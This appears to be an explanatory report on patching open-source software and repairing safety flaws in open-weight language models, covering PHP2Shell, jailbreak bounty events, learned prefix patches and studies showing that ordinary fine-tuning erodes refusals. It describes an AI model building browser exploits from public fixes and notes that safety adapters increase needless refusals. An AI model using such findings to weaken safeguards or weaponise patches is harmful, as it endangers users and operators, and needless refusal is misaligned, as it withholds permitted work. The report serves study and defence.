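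Log4j is typical in this respect. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* cites an earlier report by the company, which found that a safer version already existed for about 95% of the vulnerable components people downloaded. Only around 0.5% had no fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) explains that Sonatype calls the first problem "corrosive risk" and the second "unfixed risk". Sonatype sells a product to address corrosive risk, but it also operates the registry, which gives it unusually good data. If the figures are roughly right, more money for maintainers would not remove most of this exposure, because the maintainers have already released the fixes.

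### Why people wait

*Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula et al., 2018) studied more than 4,600 GitHub projects and found that 81.5% still used outdated versions of libraries. Outdated versions aren't necessarily unsafe, so Kula and colleagues also surveyed developers whose projects had a vulnerable dependency. Of those who answered, 69% said they hadn't known about it. Developers also described updating as extra work and responsibility, which helps explain why a warning alone often doesn't lead to an update.

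An average delay in installing fixes would be misleading because people fall into distinct groups. A speaker in a talk published by IT Revolution, a technology conference company, described one group that installs new versions within tens of days and another that takes months or even years. Each group made up 20% to 30% of the population studied, and the response to Log4Shell followed the same pattern. A maintainer who releases a fix quickly therefore helps the first group a lot but does almost nothing for the second until it updates.

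The choice of programming language also matters. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that Java services typically have the most outdated dependencies, as one would expect where programmers specify exact versions. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, announced in February 2026 that 87% of organisations were running software with known, exploitable vulnerabilities. A large organisation may use thousands of libraries, and a single vulnerable one could be enough to include it in the 87%, so the figure may make the problem sound more widespread than it is.

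### How a published fix helps attackers

Anyone can compare the code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack users who haven't installed it. They can do this during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. In open-source projects, the gap often begins before users can install the fix, because the corrected code appears in a public repository before the release.

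Using the patch gap once took so much time and expertise that few attackers could do it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether an open-weight model could now do the work. The researchers used GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, to attack Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. They gave the model only what was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

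GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 hours in its fastest attempt. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline environment. A beginner with only $1,000 could not have repeated the experiment, but a criminal group that paid for the preparation once could reuse much of it for every new version.

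Attacks on the most recent versions required a second, undisclosed flaw in addition to a published fix. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the repair to make similar attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

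Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, had argued some weeks earlier that open-weight models of this strength would do little damage. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by that view but admits to being nervous about it. He points out that an attacker who has found the exploit must still set up a malicious website for people to visit. But criminals have been luring people to such sites for decades, and the step that required rare skill was turning a patch into an attack.

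Ament and colleagues want projects to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but smaller projects may find this advice hard to follow. curl, for instance, has to test its patches in public. It also quietly publishes minor fixes weeks before a release, which was reasonable when few people had the skill or patience to check every change for hidden security fixes, but a model can now check them cheaply.

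Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to, because AI models are getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could already do this with Windows updates. Users of both open and closed software therefore have less time to install a fix and check that it won't break anything.

### PHP in October 2026

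The programming language PHP powers nearly 70% of websites, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026). In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The first delay was in writing the patch. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, the few qualified people were busy, and the team made decisions by consensus, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls this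 delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and the fix came out ten weeks later.

PHP's maintainers planned to get the fix to the largest web hosts before releasing it to everyone, as Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security*. But on 20 October, two days before the target date, the two CVE numbers began circulating online. That evening CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, issued an advisory, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026). It contained no technical details, but listed the two numbers, a severity score of 9.2 and the time of the coming release. CERT-EU told organisations to find their PHP applications and consider isolating any they could not patch at once. The next day governments across Europe took websites offline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Governments across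 Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*.

PHP published the fixes on 21 October. What people could install depended on the version they had.

| What people were running | What they could install on release day |
|---|---|
| PHP 8.2 to 8.5 | An official fixed release |
| PHP 7.4, 8.0 or 8.1 | A fix in source code to build themselves, or a version repaired by a supplier |
| PHP older than 7.4 | A version repaired by a supplier, if one existed |
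| A device with PHP built in | Whatever the device's maker had ready |

In *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, Cran (2026) found that 73.5% of internet-facing PHP services that disclose their version ran PHP 8.1 or older. A few hours after the fix was released, almost none of the servers showed a fixed version. Cran works for Mallory, a company that sells information about such threats, and the 73.5% figure probably overstates the danger because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its main number. Still, people with old versions clearly had the hardest job. They could move to a newer PHP, which might break their website, or find or build a repaired copy of the old one.

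Owners of devices with PHP built in had to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix. Palo Alto Networks still had none for its firewall software early in the afternoon of release day, US Eastern time. Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, notes that PHP is also in old home routers and storage devices, though he considers these low risk as long as strangers can't reach them over a network.

Operators who already knew what software they were running could patch quickly. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours with a ready-made inventory and automated upgrades. The account promotes the tool Deniz used, but the inventory does seem to have been the main advantage. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the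 fix, and how to tell whether it had arrived. They could also easily, but wrongly, believe they were safe, because updating WordPress or Drupal does not update the PHP underneath, and a newly installed PHP has no effect until someone restarts the server processes that use it.

Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, and mass activity began shortly after its release, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reports that by 27 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA and outside researchers had confirmed that some attacks succeeded. But the first wave of mass break-ins that many people had expected did not come. Whittaker attributes this to the early distribution of the fix to large hosts and to luck, because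 the flaws were hard to exploit. On 30 October much of the internet was still unpatched. At the same pace of patching, a flaw that was easier to exploit could have done far more damage.

Two days after the release, details of another PHP flaw became public, so even people who had patched promptly would need to update again. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November.

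### Four conditions for a fix to spread

A fix spreads most easily when programmers can change a small part of the code and check the effect without re-examining everything else. Apache could switch off Log4j's dangerous feature, which few programs needed. PHP's flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses, so any repair could disrupt programs unrelated to the flaw.

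The flaw also needs a known identifier. CERT-EU could warn organisations about PHP before it knew what was wrong, because everyone could use the same two identifiers to follow the news and recognise the fix. Without an identifier, a scanner can't check a list of components for the flaw, and a user may install the fix for a different flaw and think it fixed this one.

The third condition is that the fix must be compatible with the version the user is running. Someone on PHP 8.4 could install the fix as a small update, but someone on PHP 7.0 had to deal with years of accumulated changes at once, probably during an emergency. Projects can reduce this problem by fixing older versions too, but each supported version adds to the maintainers' work.

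Finally, whoever runs the software needs a tested way to install the new version, check that everything still works, and return to the old version if it doesn't. Firefox can update itself on a personal computer. A company with its own server has to build an update process, which is much cheaper to do before an emergency.

Even with all four in place, somebody still has to install the update, as the many outdated Ollama servers show.

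## How is a safety flaw in released weights reported and repaired?

The flaws in Log4j and PHP were handled through existing channels: a private address for reports, a CVE number, an advisory and a new release. A bug in Ollama can be handled the same way. When harmful behaviour comes from a model's weights, such channels are less consistently available, and it is often unclear what would count as a repair.

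### Where to send a report

Meta's usage policy for its Llama models lists separate contacts for faults in the model, risky output, security bugs and misuse by other people. DeepSeek's page for R1 gives a general service address. OpenAI asks people to report unsafe behaviour separately from security flaws. None of the three companies states in these notices how long it will keep repairing a released model, and all three supply their weights "as is". The maintainers of the programming language PHP limit how long they repair each version, which is why only the newer versions got an official fix in October 2026.

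In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a fuller system for reporting flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard format for their reports. Companies would accept reports of every kind of flaw and protect people who tested their models in good faith. A shared service would pass each report to everyone it concerned.

Parts of this now exist. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard "safe harbor" promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne names the 2025 proposal among the recommendations it follows. The promise matters most for hosted models, because researchers who download the weights can test them without an account that the company could close.

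Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have also built a reporting form. In *FLARE-AI*, they first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four accepted reports about only one company's products, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same attack might work on several companies' models, so someone who finds a flaw has to fill in a different form for each company.

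Longpre and colleagues' form for reporting flaws has six required fields. The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the software writes a machine-readable report and, if the finder agrees, sends it to the relevant developers and public databases. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try prototypes on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work the flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, which matter a great deal for open weights.

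### Should a model's behaviour get a CVE number?

A CVE number would let everyone downstream refer to the same flaw, but companies that assign these numbers generally assign them only to flaws in code. OpenAI's CVE assignment policy (2025) covers exploitable flaws in software it distributes, including those that users have to fix themselves. It excludes hallucinations (false statements by a model) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that companies' wider disclosure policies usually accept reports of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training data, but treat harmful output and hallucination inconsistently.

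NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against extending CVEs to models. In NVIDIA's view, a model should get a CVE only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and if the fault is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users fix it. NVIDIA argues that almost nothing meets both conditions. Any model will sometimes fail when given a cleverly worded prompt, so a CVE would only restate a weakness that all models share. If malicious code runs when someone loads a model file, the fault lies in the loading software. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that someone has deliberately trained to respond to a hidden trigger.

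NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in where this line falls. Its second test is also less convincing for open weights than for hosted models. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, a thought experiment from 2021, points out that a trained model has a defined version, can stay in use for a long time and can be vulnerable. If a developer published corrected weights, users could use a vulnerability number to identify which download to replace. Deciding which models are affected is harder, since a corrected version may still misbehave occasionally.

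The organisation that runs the CVE system has been slow to settle the matter. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that a working group was drafting guidance on AI in January 2025 and that the Board was still discussing a draft in October. The draft covered unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads). The working group said most problems arose in applications, not models, and NVIDIA argues much the same.

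### When is a bad answer a flaw?

A single bad answer is weaker evidence of a flaw in a model than a crash is of a flaw in a program. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a report about a model has to meet a statistical standard, because even a model that is right 99% of the time is expected to be wrong occasionally.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the open-weight model OLMo, tried to apply such a standard at a hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the event. The organisers wrote deliberately overambitious documentation for OLMo and invited 495 people to show where the model fell short of it. A panel judged whether each report justified changing the documentation. It received 200 reports in two days and paid out $7,400.

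Panel members rejected most reports at the first check, usually because the hacker had shown a single failure of a known kind instead of a pattern. On the first day, they added $50 prizes for interesting single failures, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Hackers then submitted so many individual jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer learned to collect evidence of general failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review, which suggests that a developer who invites reports on a popular model needs researchers to assess them as well as a way to receive them.

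A severity scale would help decide which reports to handle first. Anthropic published an early draft of one for jailbreaks in July 2026, but based it on a model that it hosts. A scale for open weights would also have to account for how many copies are in use and whether anyone can still change them.

### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | Who can make it | What the user has to do | Main cost | How it can fail |
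|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer, or anyone else with suitable data and computers | Download the whole model again and retest it | Training, large downloads and retesting | It breaks something that worked, or users keep the old copy |
| Adapter or learned prefix | Usually the developer, but outsiders can too | Load a small extra file in software that supports it | A few hours of training for a small model, then retesting | It fits only one model, or undoes an earlier repair |
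| New chat template or system prompt | The developer, a hosting company or a product builder | Replace a text file or change a setting | Very little | The model follows the new instruction only some of the time |
| Filter model | The developer or another supplier | Run a second model alongside the first | Extra computing and delay on each request | It misses harmful text, blocks harmless text or is badly connected |

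New weights can change a model more deeply than other repairs, but they also make the most work for users. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 13 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion about 130. A company with a fast connection can download either easily, but it also has to repeat its own tests. People who use a derivative don't get the fix until somebody rebuilds the derivative from the new weights.

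An adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies. The usual kind, called LoRA, adds small tables of numbers inside the model's layers, and a user can remove it if it causes trouble. Because an adapter changes the model's internal calculations, one made for a particular model generally will not work on another.

Changing the system prompt is the quickest repair, as OpenAI's stopgap for GPT-4o showed. Replacing a chat template can take longer than its file size suggests, because some compressed formats store the template inside the model file, where whoever republished the model has to update it. A short instruction is also a weak repair. When Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, told an unsafe version of Mistral-7B to respond safely, the share of harmful requests it answered fell only from 70% to 57%, and deliberate jailbreaks still succeeded every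 time.

A filter model checks the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and intervenes when it detects something harmful. Developers can update it without changing the main model, but it has to be connected correctly. At the OLMo event, the panel discovered that OLMo's filter, WildGuard, was set up more permissively than they had expected. When it detected harm, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier. Retraining OLMo would not have corrected the setting, so whoever receives a report has to test the complete system before deciding what to repair.

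### A patch made of 50 invented words

Arif and colleagues, most of them at IBM, wanted a repair that a company could send out between major releases. Their patch is a short learned prefix placed before the user's input. It works like a system prompt but is not made of real words.

A language model first turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. The patch adds 50 more lists, or 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's size. These numbers don't have to match any word, so training can adjust them freely to influence the answers that follow.

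To make a patch, the researchers need the flawed model and a safer one to act as a reference. They only need to see the reference model's answers, so it can be one that they reach over the internet. The training has two stages:

1. The reference model answers a set of risky prompts. The researchers adjust the prefix until the flawed model becomes more likely to produce the same answers, one fragment at a time. The flawed model's own weights never change.
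2. For each prompt, the researchers pair a safe answer from the reference model with a bad answer from the flawed one. They discard pairs in which the difference is small or the "safe" answer is still harmful. They then adjust the prefix so that the model favours the safe answer over the bad one.

The second stage uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For a prompt $x$, a safe answer $y_w$ and a bad answer $y_l$, it minimises

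$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{+}(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{+}(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the original model gives an answer, and $\pi_{+}$ is the probability with the prefix added. The bracket grows when the prefix makes the safe answer more likely and the bad one less likely. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the training responds.

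Both stages were necessary. The model wrote fluently but was hardly safer after the first stage alone, while the second stage alone made it safer but worsened its writing.

The researchers tested patches against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. These are some of the results:

| Model | What they measured | Original | With patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Prompts with at least one toxic reply in 25 | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
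| Llama-3-8B | Same | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | Same | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | Sentences with a gendered word | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful requests answered | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The Llama-2 patch took about 1.7 GPU hours and 1,079 examples to make, and is 4.71 megabytes. The safer Llama-2 used as its reference took roughly 96 GPU hours to produce, so the patch takes little compute only when a suitable reference already exists. The reference doesn't have to come from the same model family. Llama-2 did better with a patch trained on answers from Aya-23 or Llama-3 than with one trained on answers from its own safer version.

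The prefix reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA adapter trained on the same data, and had about 1/200 as many parameters. It slowed the model by 2.5%, while the adapter slowed it by 24%. But users can usually avoid that 24% slowdown by merging the adapter into the weights, so the prefix's main advantages are that it is small and easy to remove.

The zeros reported for harmful requests are less certain than they look. The researchers used the same automatic classifier, LlamaGuard-3, to choose the training examples and to judge the patched models, so a patch could be fitted to that classifier in particular. They also report no test of how often the patched models refuse harmless requests, though such refusals are a common side effect of training a model to refuse. The toxicity figures depend on how many replies are generated for each prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, 18% of prompts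 still produce toxic text from a patched Llama-2-7B when it gives five replies to each, and 43% do when it gives 25.

The largest problem appears when one model needs several repairs. Arif and colleagues describe their patches as composable, meaning users can combine them, but their experiments mostly show the opposite. Averaging the toxicity and bias patches left Llama-2-7B producing toxic text on every test prompt. When they trained for toxicity, then bias, then harmful requests, the model refused harmful requests well, but 85% of the toxicity prompts again produced toxic text. That figure was 93% when they gave each risk its own prefix and used all three together. A developer using this method would have to retest every earlier repair after adding a new one, whereas software projects don't expect a new patch to undo old ones.

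Still, the method is promising for open-weight models because an outsider with the weights and access to a safer model could make a patch without the developer's help. But anyone who wants to misuse the model can leave out the prefix, just as they could leave out a system prompt or a filter. Other researchers have designed repairs for models whose safeguards weakened during fine-tuning.

### How a behavioural repair differs from a code patch

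Apache could switch off Log4j's dangerous feature, but a model's harmful behaviour rarely comes from a single part that a developer could disable. A repair instead pushes the model towards better answers in general, and can change answers that were already fine.

In one small example, Vicuna-7B with the gender-bias patch was asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes the colour grey, and another about a friend who likes collecting. It avoided "he" and "she" as intended, but it gave almost the same reply both times, describing the friend as "very social and outgoing" and not mentioning grey or collecting. The replies were still a complete success on the chosen measure, which counted only gendered words.

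A patch can also reduce a model's general knowledge. After the toxicity patch, Aya-23's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0% on a broad multiple-choice exam and from 66% to 52% on computer security questions. The two Llama models lost less than one percentage point overall, so a developer can't predict the damage to one model from tests on another.

A repair can also make harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. The patched Mistral refused all 320 harmful requests in a test, but even if those requests were a fair sample of what people will ask, its true failure rate could still be almost 1%. Users can repeat a request, and if the model fails once in a hundred attempts, someone who tries 25 times has about a 22% chance of getting a harmful answer. A tester who makes the same request only once would usually see a refusal.

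A repair can also raise a model's average score while making it fail questions it used to answer correctly. If a model answers 90 out of 100 test questions correctly before a repair and 93 afterwards, it may have gained three correct answers, or it may have gained eight and lost five. Researchers call the lost answers negative flips. A company whose product depends on one of those five is worse off with the repaired model.

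*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reviews evidence that this happens when providers update hosted models. In one study, the share of GPT-4's code that would run directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the fall came from extra formatting marks around the code, which a person could easily delete but would stop an automated system.

They also tested seven versions of Anthropic's Claude on 25 programming prompts. Tasks involving passwords and databases stayed fairly stable, but tasks requiring a strict output format often broke. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times and checked many answers by hand, so the results show which kinds of fault can occur but not how common they are.

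Chishti and colleagues recommend that companies list what their product needs from a model, test each need separately, and refuse an update that fails any of the tests. A coding assistant, for example, might have to produce valid formatting every time and no security faults, regardless of its average score. This advice suits open-weight models better than the hosted ones it was written for, because people who run their own copy can keep the old version until the new one passes. However, following it means that careful users repeat much of the same testing, and those who test most thoroughly get safety repairs later.

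### Have developers reissued weights after a complaint?

Documented cases are rare, and one of the closest comes from image generation. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and people soon used the model to make pornography, including images of real people. In November the company published version 2.0, trained from scratch on data with most sexual images removed. The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the new version drew people badly. About two weeks later, Stability AI published version 2.1, trained with a looser filter. Many users stayed with version 1.5. Stability AI presented 2.0 as a new model, not a repair, but the case shows that a safety change can damage something users value and lead them to reject it.

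In April 2025 Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided and to produce less harmful output. DeepSeek's own files did not change, so R1's users benefited only if they heard about Microsoft's version and switched to it.

Developers correct chat templates after release, but usually to fix a malfunction, such as a model failing to call other software. The OLMo panel could change the model's documentation, which at least warns users who read it.

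Developers may repair more safety flaws than the public record shows. They usually include new safety training in their next model, and some of it probably addresses complaints about the last one. But they seldom publish an advisory linking the training to those complaints, so someone still running the older model has no easy way to learn that it has a flaw the newer one lacks.

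## What happens to a model's safeguards when someone fine-tunes it?

Fine-tuning a model can accidentally undo part of its training to refuse harmful requests, even if the developer did that training well. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. They then fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Its reply to the same request now began with a plan for the robbery, although nothing in the examples encourages robbing banks. A copy they fine-tuned on school maths problems still refused.

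Only the model's behaviour changes. The files load and run normally, so whoever fine-tuned it gets no warning unless they test for the change.

### How ordinary training wears refusals away

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, after it has learned from an enormous amount of text. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research suggesting that this training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights. Those first words matter because the model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I can't" and giving a plan after "1. Plan".

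Answers in the Alpaca dataset nearly always start by complying with the request. Fine-tuning on them makes a model more likely to start its own answers that way, and the dataset has few or no refusals to offset this. The training changes some of the weights that produce refusals, so it can make refusals less likely even though no example mentions anything harmful.

According to *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues were the first to show, in 2023, that fine-tuning a leading model on an ordinary instruction collection made it comply with more harmful requests. They suggested that the model might forget the difference between harmful and harmless requests, or that its training to be helpful might compete with its training to refuse.

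Cao and colleagues tested the first idea with probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal numbers whether a request is harmful. They fitted probes to eight original models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template and just before the answer starts, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions whose refusals had weakened.

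A fine-tuned model still seems to contain the information that a request is harmful, but that information leads to a refusal less often. If so, a repair may not have to teach the model again to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other datasets.

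Other explanations may also be partly right. One is that a model stays safe only while its weights remain within a limited range, and training for a new task can push them out of it. Another is that a model tends to drift back towards the behaviour it learned in its original training, which used far more data than the safety training did.

### How much refusal models lose

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with adapters. After training on Alpaca, a collection of instructions, the share of harmful requests that seven of these models answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Dolly, another instruction collection, had the same effect, and a collection of programming instructions added 15 points. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before training and between 34% and 59% afterward, depending on the collection. The larger Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to between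 13% and 22%. When the researchers changed all the weights of two models instead of using an adapter, the share reached 41% to 84%.

When each combination of model and data was run three times with only the random seed changed, the results typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. A fine-tuner who tests one version and then repeats the training therefore has to test again.

Seth and colleagues at the AI company Lexsi Labs used smaller models and more subjects. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points after fine-tuning.

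| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code left Llama-3.2-3B refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests but barely changed Qwen3-4B, so a fine-tuner can't predict the damage from the subject of the training data alone. A single benchmark can also mislead, since Llama-3.1-8B trained on medicine refused 79.5% of requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another.

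Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on medical exam questions did little harm to safeguards. But when Seth and colleagues trained an assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87% to 57.5%. The form of the data may matter more than the subject, because conversations teach a model how to reply to a person, which exam questions mostly don't do.

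In another case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to draw out unfair lending decisions, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. A lender who ran only the general tests would have missed the problem.

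### When safety does not fall

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned four models on five datasets and asked each version 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then rarer again. After five passes, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 27% to 8.5% after maths training. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended up less safe on average.

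Training length may explain part of the difference. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, which may be when the damage is near its worst. Nobody has yet explained why safety recovers with more training.

The type of data also matters, but it doesn't reliably predict how much safety a model will lose. Maths training caused little loss in most of these experiments, perhaps because worked solutions look so unlike replies to a person. Yet in Cao and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of harmful requests that OLMo-2-13B answered by 23 to 35 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that maths training substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, a model that hardly changed in the other two studies that counted refusals.

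Some of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Cao and colleagues counted how often a model complied, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful answers, and a model can respond to a dangerous question without saying anything dangerous. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), found that results also shifted with details such as how randomly the model chose its words.

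Fine-tuning can also break a model in a way that looks like a loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic judge marked many of these letters as unsafe, which helped raise the model's measured rate of harmful answers to 49%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a model's answers make sense before trusting a safety score.

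### Public fine-tunes and a repair they can share

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested models that others had published on Hugging Face, and built a small add-on to restore the models' safety without retraining. Both researchers work at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology.

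They chose four small base models with many derivatives and collected 2,688 of those derivatives. They narrowed the list by searching the model cards for words about fine-tuning and safety, then had a language model check which cards described the task, method, data and any safety measures. They then picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models. Their main tests cover eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B and four derived from Qwen3-1.7B. They later added four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B.

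This sample is not random, and the main models are small. It also includes some models whose makers deliberately removed refusals or trained them on harmful data. One of the eight Llama models predates Meta's instruction and safety training, so it never had the safeguards that the others might have lost. Without it, the average safety loss among the Llama models falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1.

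To build the add-on, Han and Takahashi gave the original model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. For each layer, they recorded the internal numbers just before the answer and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, $v$, along which the two kinds of request differ. They then changed the weights $W$ that produce the layer's output by

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

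This multiplies the part of the output along $v$ by $1+\lambda$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the setting for the small models, that part grows by 20%. The idea is that a fine-tuned model still has a weakened version of the signal that leads to refusal, and the add-on strengthens it.

Finding the directions for a small model took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The same adapter works on any derivative with the same architecture and base model. It doesn't work on models from another family, because the directions for Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated.

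Han and Takahashi scored every model from 0 to 100 on four measures, using 15 benchmarks. In each cell below, the first figure is the average change after fine-tuning, and the second is the further change from the adapter. A higher score is better on every measure.

| Base model | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Avoiding needless refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −4.9, then +8.5 | −4.8, then +2.9 | +2.6, then −2.1 | −9.5, then 0.0 |
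| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.7, then +3.5 | −2.3, then +9.0 | −20.1, then −1.9 | −9.2, then +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4, then +1.3 | −8.4, then +3.9 | −3.8, then −4.4 | −13.4, then +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −2.3, then +5.6 | +0.1, then +3.1 | −3.5, then −7.6 | −8.5, then −2.5 |

Fine-tuning did not make these models uniformly less safe. The Qwen3-1.7B derivatives refused harmless requests far more often than the original, and every group lost general ability. The adapter improved average safety in all four groups but also made needless refusals more common in each. On Qwen3.5-27B, the drawbacks slightly outweighed the gains. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter did not appear to reduce general ability, but the original model scored only 16.9 on that measure, which leaves little room to detect a decline.

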